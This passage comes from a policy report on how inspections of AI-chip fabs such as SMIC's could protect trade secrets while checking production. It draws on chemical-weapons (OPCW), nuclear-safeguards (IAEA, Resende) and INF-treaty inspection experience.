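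Nobody at the site can rule on whether the inspected state has made a reasonable effort. The state decides how far to lift a shroud. The inspectors can't force it to do more, but their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. The state may ask the OPCW to keep confidential details out of the final report, but the OPCW can refuse. The state also can't keep facts out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors, after consulting it, still consider them relevant to compliance.

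The report then goes to the Executive Council, which decides whether there has been a breach. Member states elect the governments that sit on the Council, and the government under suspicion can be one of them. Sudan won a seat in 2024 and has held it while the Council examines allegations that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons such as chlorine. It will lose the seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). The Council would also judge a dispute about access to a factory.

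A similar council for AI chips would also have the problem that the governments best able to judge whether a fab needed to cover a machine mostly have chip industries of their own, including some that compete with SMIC. A technical panel could advise the council, but the inspectors' view of whether they saw enough would probably still matter most.

### Routine inspections of declared plants

A chip agreement mostly needs something closer to the Convention's routine inspections, which are regular checks of declared sites. In these, inspectors' rights depend on the chemical. The Convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and the chemicals most closely related to them, and has the strictest rules. Schedule 2 contains other dangerous chemicals that industry uses in fairly small amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes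 in bulk, such as phosgene. Parts VII to IX of the Verification Annex cover Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

| Rule | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before inspectors reach the plant | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length, without an extension | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Facility agreement | Yes, unless both sides agree that they don't need one | Only if the inspected state asks | Only if the inspected state asks |
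| Access to records | Yes, as needed to check production and diversion | Only if both sides agree that it would help | Only if both sides agree that it would help |
| Managed access at the declared plant itself | Not by default | Not by default | Yes, if the state wants it |

According to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, such a visit begins with a briefing by the plant, lasting up to three hours, on subjects that include access restrictions and confidentiality rules. The inspectors then have unimpeded access to the plant site, within the limits of their mandate and any facility agreement, and can ask questions and look at records.

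A facility agreement is a standing document that sets out how inspectors will work at one site. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires it to specify which areas they may enter, what they may do there, which records they may see, how they may take samples and which instruments they may use. It also covers the storage of confidential material at the plant. At a Schedule 2 site, the agreement governs inspectors' access beyond the declared plant. If there is no agreement, the managed-access rules of Part X apply to that access.

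SMIC's advanced fab would most resemble a Schedule 2 site. Inspectors at these sites check, among other things, that production matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted the product, so they routinely get records. Part VII also lists the places they may visit, including the outside of the reaction vessels, which would correspond to the outside of an etching machine. But the list also includes the control equipment, which in a fab would mean the screens.

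For a fab, the main advantage of a facility agreement is time to prepare. Months before the first visit, SMIC could make dust-free covers for the right screens, and both sides could test the query that produces the wafer count. A detailed agreement for each advanced fab looks feasible because there are few of them, whereas the OPCW deals with thousands of chemical plants. Keeping the agreements up to date could be more work than writing them, since fabs add and replace machines all the time.

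Fab inspections could also use different levels of access. Fabs that make older kinds of chip could have short visits and broad rights to restrict access, like the plants in the last column, while the few that can make AI accelerators would accept more intrusive inspections. Huawei's rivals that have chips made at SMIC would want similar limits on access to their production there. That production could count as "other parts of the site", which inspectors enter only for a stated reason.

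Even a well-planned visit may interrupt production. In the United States, the 2003 edition of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules required inspected sites to report their inspection costs to the government and suggested listing any cost of shutting down production separately.

### What inspectors may keep, and what they may repeat

Managed access limits what inspectors see, and the Confidentiality Annex covers what happens if they see secrets anyway. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, must work in the least intrusive way that still does the job, and may not record secrets they come across by accident that are unrelated to compliance.

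The OPCW's current confidentiality policy (OPCW 2017) sorts secrets into three levels by the harm a leak would cause. Leaking "restricted" information would harm someone's interests, leaking "protected" information could do substantial damage, and leaking "highly protected" information would do serious damage. Examples of the highest level include process flow diagrams, data on technological processes and their parameters, and lists of customers with the quantities sold to each. These correspond closely to a fab's process flow, recipes and order book.

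In most cases the plant can keep such material on its premises and let inspectors consult it only there. This prevents copying, but an inspector could still memorise the 11 settings of the etching recipe that Kanarik and colleagues studied, or at least their rough ranges.

The policy also covers what inspectors might take away on their equipment or clothes. A site can ask them to clean instruments, change clothes or leave personal items behind before they enter an area. It can keep parts of an instrument that hold secrets unrelated to the treaty or, as a last resort, the whole instrument. For a fab, this would be most useful for cameras and other devices with memory.

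At OPCW headquarters, staff see confidential files only if their work requires it, and the files carry codes so that a reader can't easily tell which plant they describe. Codes would hide little in the chip industry, because a file on a Chinese 7-nanometre line could only be about one or two companies.

A more serious problem for SMIC is that the OPCW routinely gives each state's annual declarations to all other member states, which need them to judge compliance. Governments receive even the declarations marked "highly protected", though they must guard them. If a chip treaty followed this model, the United States would receive the production figures that SMIC now withholds, probably without sending anyone to Shanghai. For a fab worried mainly about its output figures, the amount of detail in the declaration therefore matters more than how inspectors behave.

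The Annex forbids OPCW staff, including inspectors, to disclose secrets even after they leave the organisation, and it sets no end date. The individual secrecy agreements they sign cover only their employment and the next five years. BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, which sets out American rules on the subject, mentions only the five-year period. Five years may be too short for a fab. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and knowledge of how to make them is still valuable to a company trying to catch up.

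If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate, and must issue a progress report if this takes more than three months. Careless handling that creates a clear risk of disclosure is a violation even if no information is disclosed. Current staff face disciplinary measures. The penalties for former staff are a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again and the loss of benefits such as pension money. For a serious breach that has caused damage, the Director-General can also waive the person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The administrative penalties look small next to what a rival might pay an engineer who knew SMIC's recipes, so deterrence would have to depend mostly on the threat of prosecution.

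A state unhappy with the investigation can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people, four from each of five world regions. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it issues a report with nonbinding recommendations. Two states in a dispute can agree to binding arbitration. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff.

Companies have no direct part in this, so SMIC would have to persuade the Chinese government to complain on its behalf. A foreign toolmaker whose machine stood in SMIC's fab would be worse placed, because China, as the state providing the information, would choose its level of protection. The toolmaker's own government could allege a leak, but it would first have to find out about it.

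### How American law protects a company's secrets

The United States added its own protections when it put the Convention into domestic law. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* defines confidential business information to cover trade secrets and privileged commercial or financial information, including "any plant design process, technology, or operating method". The definition also covers any operating input or result that identifies how much of a chemical a plant makes. BIS's version has a comma after "design", which makes it clearer that a process counts as a secret in its own right. A recipe, a process flow and a list of tool settings would all fit the definition.

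A site can't necessarily hide a secret of this kind. The company has to point out its secrets, and the host team, the officials who escort the inspectors, then decides which ones the inspectors need to see. The company can remove or cover the others. The OPCW has to protect any secrets the inspectors see. Under the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, the public can't obtain these through a freedom-of-information request, with some exceptions, but congressional committees can demand them in writing.

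American law also partly makes up for the OPCW's lack of liability. A company that loses a secret through an inspection can sue the United States government for compensation, but must give a year's notice for large claims. The company must first present enough evidence to make a leak plausible, and the government must then prove the claim wrong. The government can try to recover the money from those responsible. A foreign inspector whose leak made the United States government liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, and a foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five, although the president can waive the sanctions on governments.

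China could pass a similar law for its fabs. It would give SMIC someone to sue, and the government a financial reason to escort inspectors carefully. But SMIC would still need some evidence of a leak. An American court considers, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. Stolen etching settings would be hard to detect that way, because a rival's finished chip would not reveal the settings used to make it.

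## What trial and routine inspections of chemical plants have shown

While diplomats in Geneva were still drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, several states held National Trial Inspections at their own sites and reported the results to the negotiators. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reviewed what those states had learned about keeping secrets.

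### Trials at sites with something to hide

Britain held four trials at military sites to test random selective access, in which inspectors see only a random sample. It concluded that inspectors could work effectively without learning anything confidential, even at a site that stores nuclear weapons. Other trials showed that modern instruments would let inspectors check ammunition depots without compromising secrets.

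This is encouraging for fabs up to a point. An inspector in a nuclear weapons store is looking for chemical munitions, which are different objects from the warheads the host wants to hide, so covering the warheads hardly hinders the inspector. At SMIC's fab, the evidence of undeclared dies would be on the same machines and computers as the secrets. Britain also had a reason to report that the method worked, because it was judging its own exercise and had proposed random selective access to the other negotiators.

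East Germany proposed a different method, which the United States tested in two trials. Inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results leave doubts. At a fab, they might first compare shipping records with customs records, then count wafer carriers, and ask for the machines' logs only if the numbers disagreed. An honest fab would reveal very little. But a fab with convincing false records would also pass the first check, so inspectors would probably sometimes have to go further at random.

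Britain continued to hold trial inspections at government sites. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) reports a talk about them by John Walker of the British Foreign Office. The hosts mainly wanted to protect national security and intelligence. Walker's first lesson was that a host that prepares its site carefully can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive.

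Several of the other lessons concern trust. When a host seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected it was steering them. A host that didn't know an answer did better to find it than to give an incomplete or wrong one. Walker advised hosts to use paperwork that domestic regulators already require, and advised inspectors to follow audit trails and look for anomalies. Fabs have plenty of this paperwork, including customs forms and tax records, and little of it would mention a recipe.

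Walker's lessons are advice on how to behave, and they include no measure of how much the inspectors worked out about the things the hosts had covered, which is what a fab owner would most want to know. The organisers of a trial at a fab could measure this by putting a former process engineer on the inspection team, asking them afterwards to write down everything they had inferred about one etching step, and comparing the answer with the real recipe. Approximate answers should count as leaks, because the study by Kanarik and colleagues suggests that even a rough range for each setting would help a competitor.

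According to Tucker, eight countries had held trial challenge inspections by 2002: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. OPCW representatives took part in some of them. Each team had roughly ten people, which Tucker considered a serious limitation because a large military or chemical site could need many more. In a fictional case that 28 experts discussed at a workshop that year, a chemical complex of about 700 acres needed 30 inspectors, and the available flights could carry only 20 a day. Fab production floors are far smaller than 700 acres, so a team of ten might be enough, and fewer people would learn the fab's secrets.

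### Nobody has held a real challenge inspection

No state had requested a challenge inspection by late October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The organisation has held only exercises, so nobody knows how the managed-access rules for these inspections would work with a suspected host that had a real violation to hide.

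The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty by 2002, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Tucker lists considerations that influence such decisions, including the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. In March 2026, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) described the allegations against Sudan as a matter for the member states, which were holding a dialogue about them. The inspectorate has no power to act there on its own initiative.

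The fear of retaliation would be at least as strong in a chip agreement. The United States and China both have fabs with valuable secrets, and each could respond to a challenge inspection by demanding one in return. The right to request challenge inspections might deter cheating even if nobody used it, but depending on it to detect undeclared wafers would be unwise.

The OPCW's work in Syria has been the nearest thing to an inspection under suspicion, though the OPCW has done it under separate decisions and not as a challenge inspection. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stock of chemical weapons. The OPCW had verified the destruction of that stock by January 2016, but it could never verify that the declaration was complete, and it says the government of the time continually tried to mislead it. Since 2014 it has raised 26 problems with Syria's declarations, of which it had resolved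 seven by March 2026.

The Syrian government that took over in December 2024 has been much more cooperative, but evidence still disappeared. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old government told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors had to wait until the area was safe to visit, and they asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where the team found parts that may have come from them.

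The Syrian case shows that asking a government to leave evidence in place does little to protect that evidence, even when the government says it wants to help. Wafers are much easier to move than gas cylinders, and an inspectorate that expected a delay would want seals or cameras on them beforehand. Because the case involved war and a collapsed state rather than trade secrets, it can't show whether covering a screen would satisfy a suspicious inspector.

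### What inspectors see on an ordinary visit

Routine inspections have provided much more experience than trial inspections. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of industrial sites in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, and the total has very probably passed 5,000 since. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the British government office that implements the treaty (the UKNA), explains what companies should expect.

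A team usually has two to four inspectors. Two British officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down escort them. The inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant's manufacturing processes, because the company doesn't have to declare them. After a briefing and perhaps a tour, they visit the places where the plant makes, uses or stores the declared chemicals. They also typically ask to see control rooms, laboratories, waste treatment and maintenance workshops. They may watch staff operate equipment but don't operate it themselves.

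Inspectors then check the quantities with a mass balance. For a plant that handles scheduled chemicals, they add up what it produced, bought and imported over one to three years or more, and compare the total with what it used, sold, exported, sent away as waste and lost on site. To do this, they go through production records, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts.

Inspectors of Schedule 2 plants, which SMIC's advanced fab would most resemble, also commonly ask for standard operating procedures and process diagrams. The equivalent documents in a fab would be the recipes and the process flow. Routine inspections of these plants can therefore reveal more than a fab is likely to accept, yet chemical companies have operated under them since 1997.

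A mass balance would be awkward for a fab too. Inspectors could compare the number of blank wafers that entered the fab with the number that left or were scrapped, but extending the balance to working dies would reveal the yield.

At the end of an inspection, the company reads a draft of the report and can suggest corrections or point out sensitive information. The British officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent.

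Companies can use managed access, but the UKNA advises them to do so sparingly, because routine use would raise suspicion and lead to more requests for information. Walker's lesson was that hosts who are too helpful can also look suspicious, so a company has only a narrow range of behaviour that looks innocent. A fab would have to cover something in almost every room, so it could not use managed access sparingly. It would be better to agree on the covers in advance, so that inspectors would expect them and not find them suspicious.

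### What the inspection figures show

The OPCW (2025) breaks down its 2024 inspections by type of site. The average number of inspector days (an inspector day is one inspector working for one day) gives a rough idea of how closely the inspectors looked.

| Kind of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 21 |
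| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 8 |

Counting all 5,000 inspections as evidence about fabs would greatly overstate the evidence, because more than two thirds were at plants in the last row, which get the lightest treatment. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit an average plant of that kind about once every 32 years. The most relevant experience for fabs comes from Schedule 2 plants, where the OPCW carried out 42 inspections in 2024 and 49 in 2025.

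None of the 200 inspections in 2024 ended in an "uncertainty". According to the UKNA, inspectors record one if missing records prevent them from completing the mass balance, or if they don't get enough access to rule out the production of Schedule 1 chemicals. So nothing the plants hid that year stopped the inspectors from reaching a conclusion. This is probably the best evidence that inspectors can check compliance while plants protect their trade secrets. It would be stronger if the figures showed how many plants had covered or withheld anything, since an inspection at a plant that hid nothing doesn't test managed access.

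The inspectors did find smaller problems. Eleven inspections raised an issue requiring further attention, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure, and in 108 the team recommended adding information to the declaration. Mistakes in declarations led to three other visits to sites that weren't subject to inspection.

International shipments were harder to reconcile. States declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023 that were above the reporting threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them (70%). Most of these discrepancies are presumably clerical. If honest countries disagree this often about shipments of chemicals, fab inspectors should expect many innocent mismatches between the dies SMIC reports making and the chips Huawei reports shipping. They would have to ask about each mismatch that looked serious, and many of the answers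 would involve customers, stock or yield.

The number of inspections also depends on circumstances unrelated to the plants. The OPCW held 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026, but its Director-General warned in March that rising costs, poor security and restrictions in some countries might make this impossible.

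Such an interruption does limited harm where plant operators expect a visit only every three or four years, as those running Schedule 2 plants in Britain do. It would matter much more at SMIC's fab, where inspectors who missed a year would have to reconstruct that year's output from records that SMIC controls. A chip agreement would probably need some instruments that keep working when inspectors can't visit.

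### Samples and residues

OPCW inspectors rarely take samples at chemical plants. Between 2015 and 2024, they did so in 55 of 1,923 industry inspections, or about 3%. The number of inspections with sampling fell from 11 in 2015 to none in 2021 and 2022, then rose to six in 2024. So even in chemistry, where a sample can prove a lot, inspectors rely mostly on records, questions and what they can see.

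A sample can also reveal how a plant makes its product. Residue from a pipe or a drain may contain raw materials, solvents and by-products as well as the product, and a chemist could use them to work out the process. Some residues last for months, so an inspector might learn about a process without seeing it run. In August 2025 the OPCW found traces of a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products at an undeclared site in Syria, at least eight months after the fall of the government that ran the weapons programme.

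A usual safeguard, followed in Britain, is for the plant's own staff to take the sample while the inspectors and officials watch. The inspectors analyse it on site if they can, and may send it to an outside laboratory only as a last resort. The plant can't refuse sampling altogether.

The analysis itself can also be limited. The inspectors' main instrument combines a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the chemicals in a mixture by how quickly each passes through a long, thin tube. The spectrometer breaks each chemical into charged fragments and weighs them, producing a pattern that helps identify it. Software compares the time and the pattern with those in a library of known chemicals. If the library contains only chemicals relevant to the treaty and the software displays only matches, the inspector learns whether any of those chemicals is present but nothing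 about the rest of the mixture. At the end of 2024, the OPCW's database had mass spectrometry data for 4,711 chemicals.

This method has two weaknesses. The instrument has to measure the whole mixture before the software can ignore most of it, so the machine holds the full data. Erasing the drives before the inspectors leave solves this if the plant believes the erasure is complete. The software will also miss a new weapon that isn't in the library.

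An agreement could forbid chemical sampling at a fab, because swabs and drain water would not distinguish undeclared accelerators from declared ones but might reveal which metals and gases the fab uses. If inspectors instead used a restricted library to test security modules, someone would have to add an entry for each chip designer's module and update it whenever the design changed.

### How the drug industry fought inspections

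Drug companies had stronger reasons than chemical companies to fear sampling by inspectors. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The draft would have given each state the right to take the measures it considered necessary to protect confidential information, as long as it followed the protocol's other provisions.

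American drug companies still objected, especially to routine visits. The most valuable secret in a biotechnology plant can be the microbe or cell line that makes the product, and a single swab may pick up enough living cells to grow a copy. The companies also worried that a visit might make the public suspect them of working on weapons.

Supporters of the protocol replied that drug plants already admit government safety inspectors, who see a great deal. Several governments, including Britain's, held practice visits at drug and vaccine plants and reported that managed access could protect the companies' secrets. The United States still rejected the protocol in July 2001, partly because of the risk to business secrets, and the negotiations collapsed.

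The comparison with safety inspectors somewhat understates the risk that treaty inspections pose to trade secrets. Safety inspectors work for one government, which the company can lobby or sue, while a treaty inspector may come from a country with a competing industry. SMIC could make the same complaint about inspections of its fabs. However, a fab has nothing quite like a cell line, because a stolen wafer can't be grown into more wafers.

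Chemical companies had taken a different approach to their own treaty. Greco writes that the main Western industry associations supported it in principle, met the negotiators regularly and pressed for better protection of their secrets. They didn't get everything they wanted. The European association, CEFIC, asked for one proposed kind of inspection to cover only Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect its members' secrets, but most Western governments thought that too narrow. Still, the industry had helped design the inspections before they began, which may have contributed as much to their acceptance as any particular safeguard. If a chip agreement didn't involve SMIC, Huawei and the toolmakers until the first visit, its reception would probably be more like the biological protocol's.

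### Whether inspectors have leaked secrets

The Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes between states over leaks, had received no cases by 2016, according to the OPCW (2016). It seems to have received none since. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, told its members that they would practise on a mock case that year and were well equipped to act "if called upon".

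The OPCW counted 25 incidents in 2023 in which member states made errors in handling confidential information, and 10 in 2024, after it had trained national officials. None of the published lapses were leaks by inspectors. Member states' errors matter to companies because a company's declaration passes through many governments' offices as well as the inspectorate's.

Hackers are another danger. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and stopped an advanced malware campaign. It says such campaigns could give an attacker access to confidential information or even full control of its computers. A successful attacker might obtain more information than any inspector could memorise.

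The obvious precaution is for the inspectorate to store less information. Sweden suggested during the negotiations that the treaty could do without facility agreements, which it thought too costly. Greco reports that this would also have removed the inspectorate's need to keep detailed information about each plant. The final treaty kept the agreements, and a fab's operator would want one too. But a document that lists which screens to cover, and where they are, would also show a thief what is worth stealing, so the operator could keep the only full copy at the fab.

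Secrets can also get out without anyone breaking the rules. Eight states declared stocks of chemical weapons, and one of them asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information. The OPCW has kept the name confidential and still writes "a State Party" in its annual report, but the state is widely reported to be South Korea. Outsiders could identify it from other evidence, much as analysts now estimate SMIC's output.

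The lack of disputes is weaker evidence than it looks, because a leak leads to a dispute only if someone notices it, traces it to an inspection and persuades a government to complain. Suppose nobody has found a leak from any of the 4,891 inspections up to August 2025. If every leak came to light, inspectors would be unlikely to leak secrets in more than about 0.06% of inspections. (This is the usual 95% upper limit when no cases are observed, which is three divided by the number of inspections.) If only one leak in a hundred came to light, the limit would rise to about 6%.

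The difference matters a lot for a site that inspectors visit often. Over ten years of monthly inspections, a fab would have about a 7% chance of at least one leak if the leak rate were 0.06% per inspection, and a leak would be almost certain if the rate were 6%. Both rates are upper limits and the true rates could be far lower, but a fab owner can't tell from the absence of complaints which is closer to the truth.

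Chemical plants and fabs differ in how much a visitor can learn. A typical chemical inspector sees a plant only once, and many plants make products that companies have known how to make for decades. SMIC's N+3 line is one of very few of its kind, and an inspector who returned every month would see which machines had arrived, which had gone and how fast production was growing. But a rival would need much more information to copy a fab's process. A chemical process may depend on a handful of conditions that one person could remember, while making an Ascend 950 die takes thousands of steps. An inspector who memorised the recipe for one step would have something valuable but could not reproduce the process from it, so a fab could protect itself a good deal by never letting the same person see the settings for many steps.

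## Inspections beside secret machines: uranium enrichment plants and missile factories

Chemical inspectors mostly visit plants that make well-known products in well-known ways. At a uranium enrichment plant the machines are secret, and inspectors have worked next to them since the 1980s. Missile factories hold comparable secrets, but inspectors there spent years watching the gate without going in. Baker's scheme for AI chips borrows from both kinds of inspection.

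### Why inspectors had to enter the centrifuge halls

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs need around 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a uranium gas very fast in a tall, thin cylinder, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant connects many with pipes to form a cascade, and puts several cascades in one hall.

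The most valuable secrets, such as the rotor's material, bearings and speed, are inside the centrifuge casings. But a centrifuge's length, which is visible from outside, also gives some indication of its capacity, because its theoretical maximum output is proportional to its length.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't use civil nuclear plants for weapons. Its inspectors can weigh and sample the uranium that enters and leaves a cascade hall. However, an operator could bring in undeclared uranium, or reconnect some of the cascades to produce weapons-grade material, and the amounts in the declared cylinders would still balance. Inspectors had to see inside the hall to rule this out.

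According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), governments and inspectorates argued about access to sensitive areas for more than a decade before the project of that name produced a model approach in the early 1980s. The project brought together the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom, and six countries with an interest in centrifuges (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany). The British, Dutch and West Germans, who were partners in enrichment, had great difficulty negotiating as a bloc. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch government would make its own deal for the plant at Almelo.

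Inspections of SMIC's fab could cause similar disputes, since it contains machines from several countries whose governments might want a say in what inspectors see. If a dispute over access lasted as long as the one over centrifuges, it would span several generations of chips.

The six countries settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. The operator knows roughly how many visits to expect, typically four to twelve a year, but not when they will happen. The operator must let inspectors into a cascade hall within two hours of a request. Inspectors follow an agreed route with an escort and look at the pipes, valves and connections to see whether anything has changed, but they don't look inside the centrifuges. They can hold a radiation detector against a pipe to confirm that the gas inside is not highly enriched. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces to collect uranium particles,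 which can reveal past enrichment.

The two-hour limit gives the operator enough time to cover a few things and find an escort, but not enough to reconnect a cascade and clear away the evidence.

The arrangement became routine. By October 2004 the IAEA was inspecting ten centrifuge facilities in addition to the new Brazilian one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

### What a two-hour rule would do in a fab

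A fab can switch to a forbidden design much faster than a centrifuge plant can. A lithography machine needs only a different reticle, and it looks the same afterwards. The wafers are harder to hide because they spend about three months in the fab. Inspectors who came on twelve random days a year would have about a 97% chance of visiting at least once while a given batch was there, and about a 68% chance if they came on four.

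The inspectors would still have to find the batch. If 10 of 1,000 carriers are again undeclared and inspectors check 50 on each visit, the chance of catching the batch is about 72% with twelve visits and 35% with four. That is quite good for a method that needs no access to recipes. However, the fab's automated transport system could move ten carriers in minutes, well within the two hours before the inspectors enter.

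The agreed route would work less well in a fab. In a cascade hall, inspectors can study the pipes between the machines, which show what the plant is set up to make, without examining the machines, which hold most of the secrets. In a fab, software rather than fixed piping determines which machine each wafer carrier goes to next, so an inspector who followed the wafers would learn the process flow.

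A centrifuge plant also has one product, and whether that product is allowed depends largely on one number, the enrichment level. The detector on the pipe measures this without revealing how the centrifuge works. No single measurement distinguishes an Ascend 950 die from everything else on SMIC's production line, and examining the other dies would involve the designs of Huawei's competitors.

### What Brazil covered at Resende

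In 2004 Brazil wanted to start a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It argued that its centrifuges had a novel design and needed protection from industrial competitors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). When IAEA inspectors arrived in April, they could watch uranium enter and leave, but Brazil barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components, the Arms Control Association reported. Brazilian officials admitted that walls and coverings hid part of the equipment, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*.

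Brazil argued that inspectors needed to follow the uranium but didn't need to see the machines. Its foreign ministry said Brazil's proposed procedures would guarantee complete control of the plant's output, including the enrichment level (Agência Brasil, *Foreign Ministry releases note on uranium plant*, 2004). The ministry added that ABACC, the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, had already accepted them.

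The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to make sure that nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme, since a wall that hides a rotor design can also hide an extra pipe. Every enrichment plant also has some uranium that it can't account for, partly because the gas leaves deposits inside the equipment. Inspectors who can't see the equipment find it hard to judge whether the missing amount is reasonable.

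The two sides compromised. On 19 October, Brazil showed inspectors the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. A team returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design. Later that month, with a deal close, Brazil was still refusing full visual access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. NTI dates the agreement to November and says it satisfied both parties, though questions about it persist. The agreement appears to have given inspectors roughly the same access they had in October.

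Inspectors could still see the pipes, which was probably more important than seeing the machines, because the pipes show whether someone has reconnected a cascade. But without a good view of the machines, it was harder to estimate how much uranium the plant could enrich, and so to judge whether its declared output was plausible. Covering the lithography machines at SMIC would make capacity and declared output harder to check in the same way.

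The panels also prevented inspectors from learning where the centrifuges came from. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that Brazil's science minister said the technology was entirely Brazilian, but that rumours of a German or Pakistani design persisted. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil was more likely hiding the centrifuges' origin than protecting trade secrets. It cites evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German firm that developed centrifuges, helped Brazil. That evidence is circumstantial, and Brazil could have had both motives.

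SMIC could easily have both motives too. A cover on one of its machines might protect a Chinese toolmaker's design or conceal a foreign part that SMIC obtained despite export controls, and the inspectors would have no way to tell which. The parties could agree that inspectors will not record or report where a tool came from. This would remove one reason for covering machines, although the American government might find such an agreement hard to accept.

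The IAEA also had some leverage at Resende, because Brazil needed its approval to begin enrichment. SMIC's fab is already running, so SMIC would have much less to lose from a long argument about panels.

### Managed access in the Additional Protocol

Resende was a declared plant under ordinary nuclear safeguards. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, including some with no declared uranium. Brazil had not signed such an agreement at the time of the dispute.

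Article 7 of the model lets a state ask for managed access in order to stop the spread of information that would help someone build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. But the restrictions must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, including resolving questions about the state's declarations. The state can also tell the IAEA in advance which places at a site may need managed access.

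Countries adopt the model with small changes. The preamble to Britain's version (UK government, 2024) refers to the IAEA's duty to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and says that inspections should be no more frequent or intense than their purpose requires.

This wording suits a fab better than that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would leave the yield unprotected if a chip agreement copied it. Under a clause like Article 7, SMIC could ask to protect its yield simply because it is commercially sensitive. SMIC would then have to offer the inspectors another way to reach a credible conclusion. It could also use the advance list of sensitive places to agree on what it could cover before the first visit.

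The notice periods would be a weak point in fab inspections. Under the protocol, inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, though this can fall to two hours or less if they are already at the site for another inspection. Nuclear inspectors can often tolerate a day's delay because uranium particles are hard to clean up completely, but a fab's operator could move undeclared wafers to another city in that time.

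### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. To confirm that the Soviet Union had stopped assembling them, American inspectors moved to the edge of a missile factory in Votkinsk in July 1988. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant to watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could not go inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

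The inspectors' job was harder at Votkinsk because the factory still assembled a legal missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages, and their launch canisters (the tubes that held them) were similar in size and weight. One useful difference was the length of the second stage, 3.07 metres on the SS-25 and 2.87 metres on the SS-20. So the inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister without learning much else about one of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles.

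The treaty let inspectors weigh and measure vehicles, take images of the canisters' contents, and have eight canisters a year opened for inspection. In December 1989 the two governments settled the practical details, which are in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (Federation of American Scientists).

| Rule | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
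| Ways out | One gate with a road and a railway line | One main gate and two other exits |
| Vehicles that inspectors could look inside | Railcars, and lorries with a cargo section, at least 14 metres long | Vehicles that could hold cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres across |
| Weighing vehicles | Dropped, but either side could revive it | Dropped, but either side could revive it |
| X-rays | Part of one missile stage | None, as inspectors could look at the stages directly |

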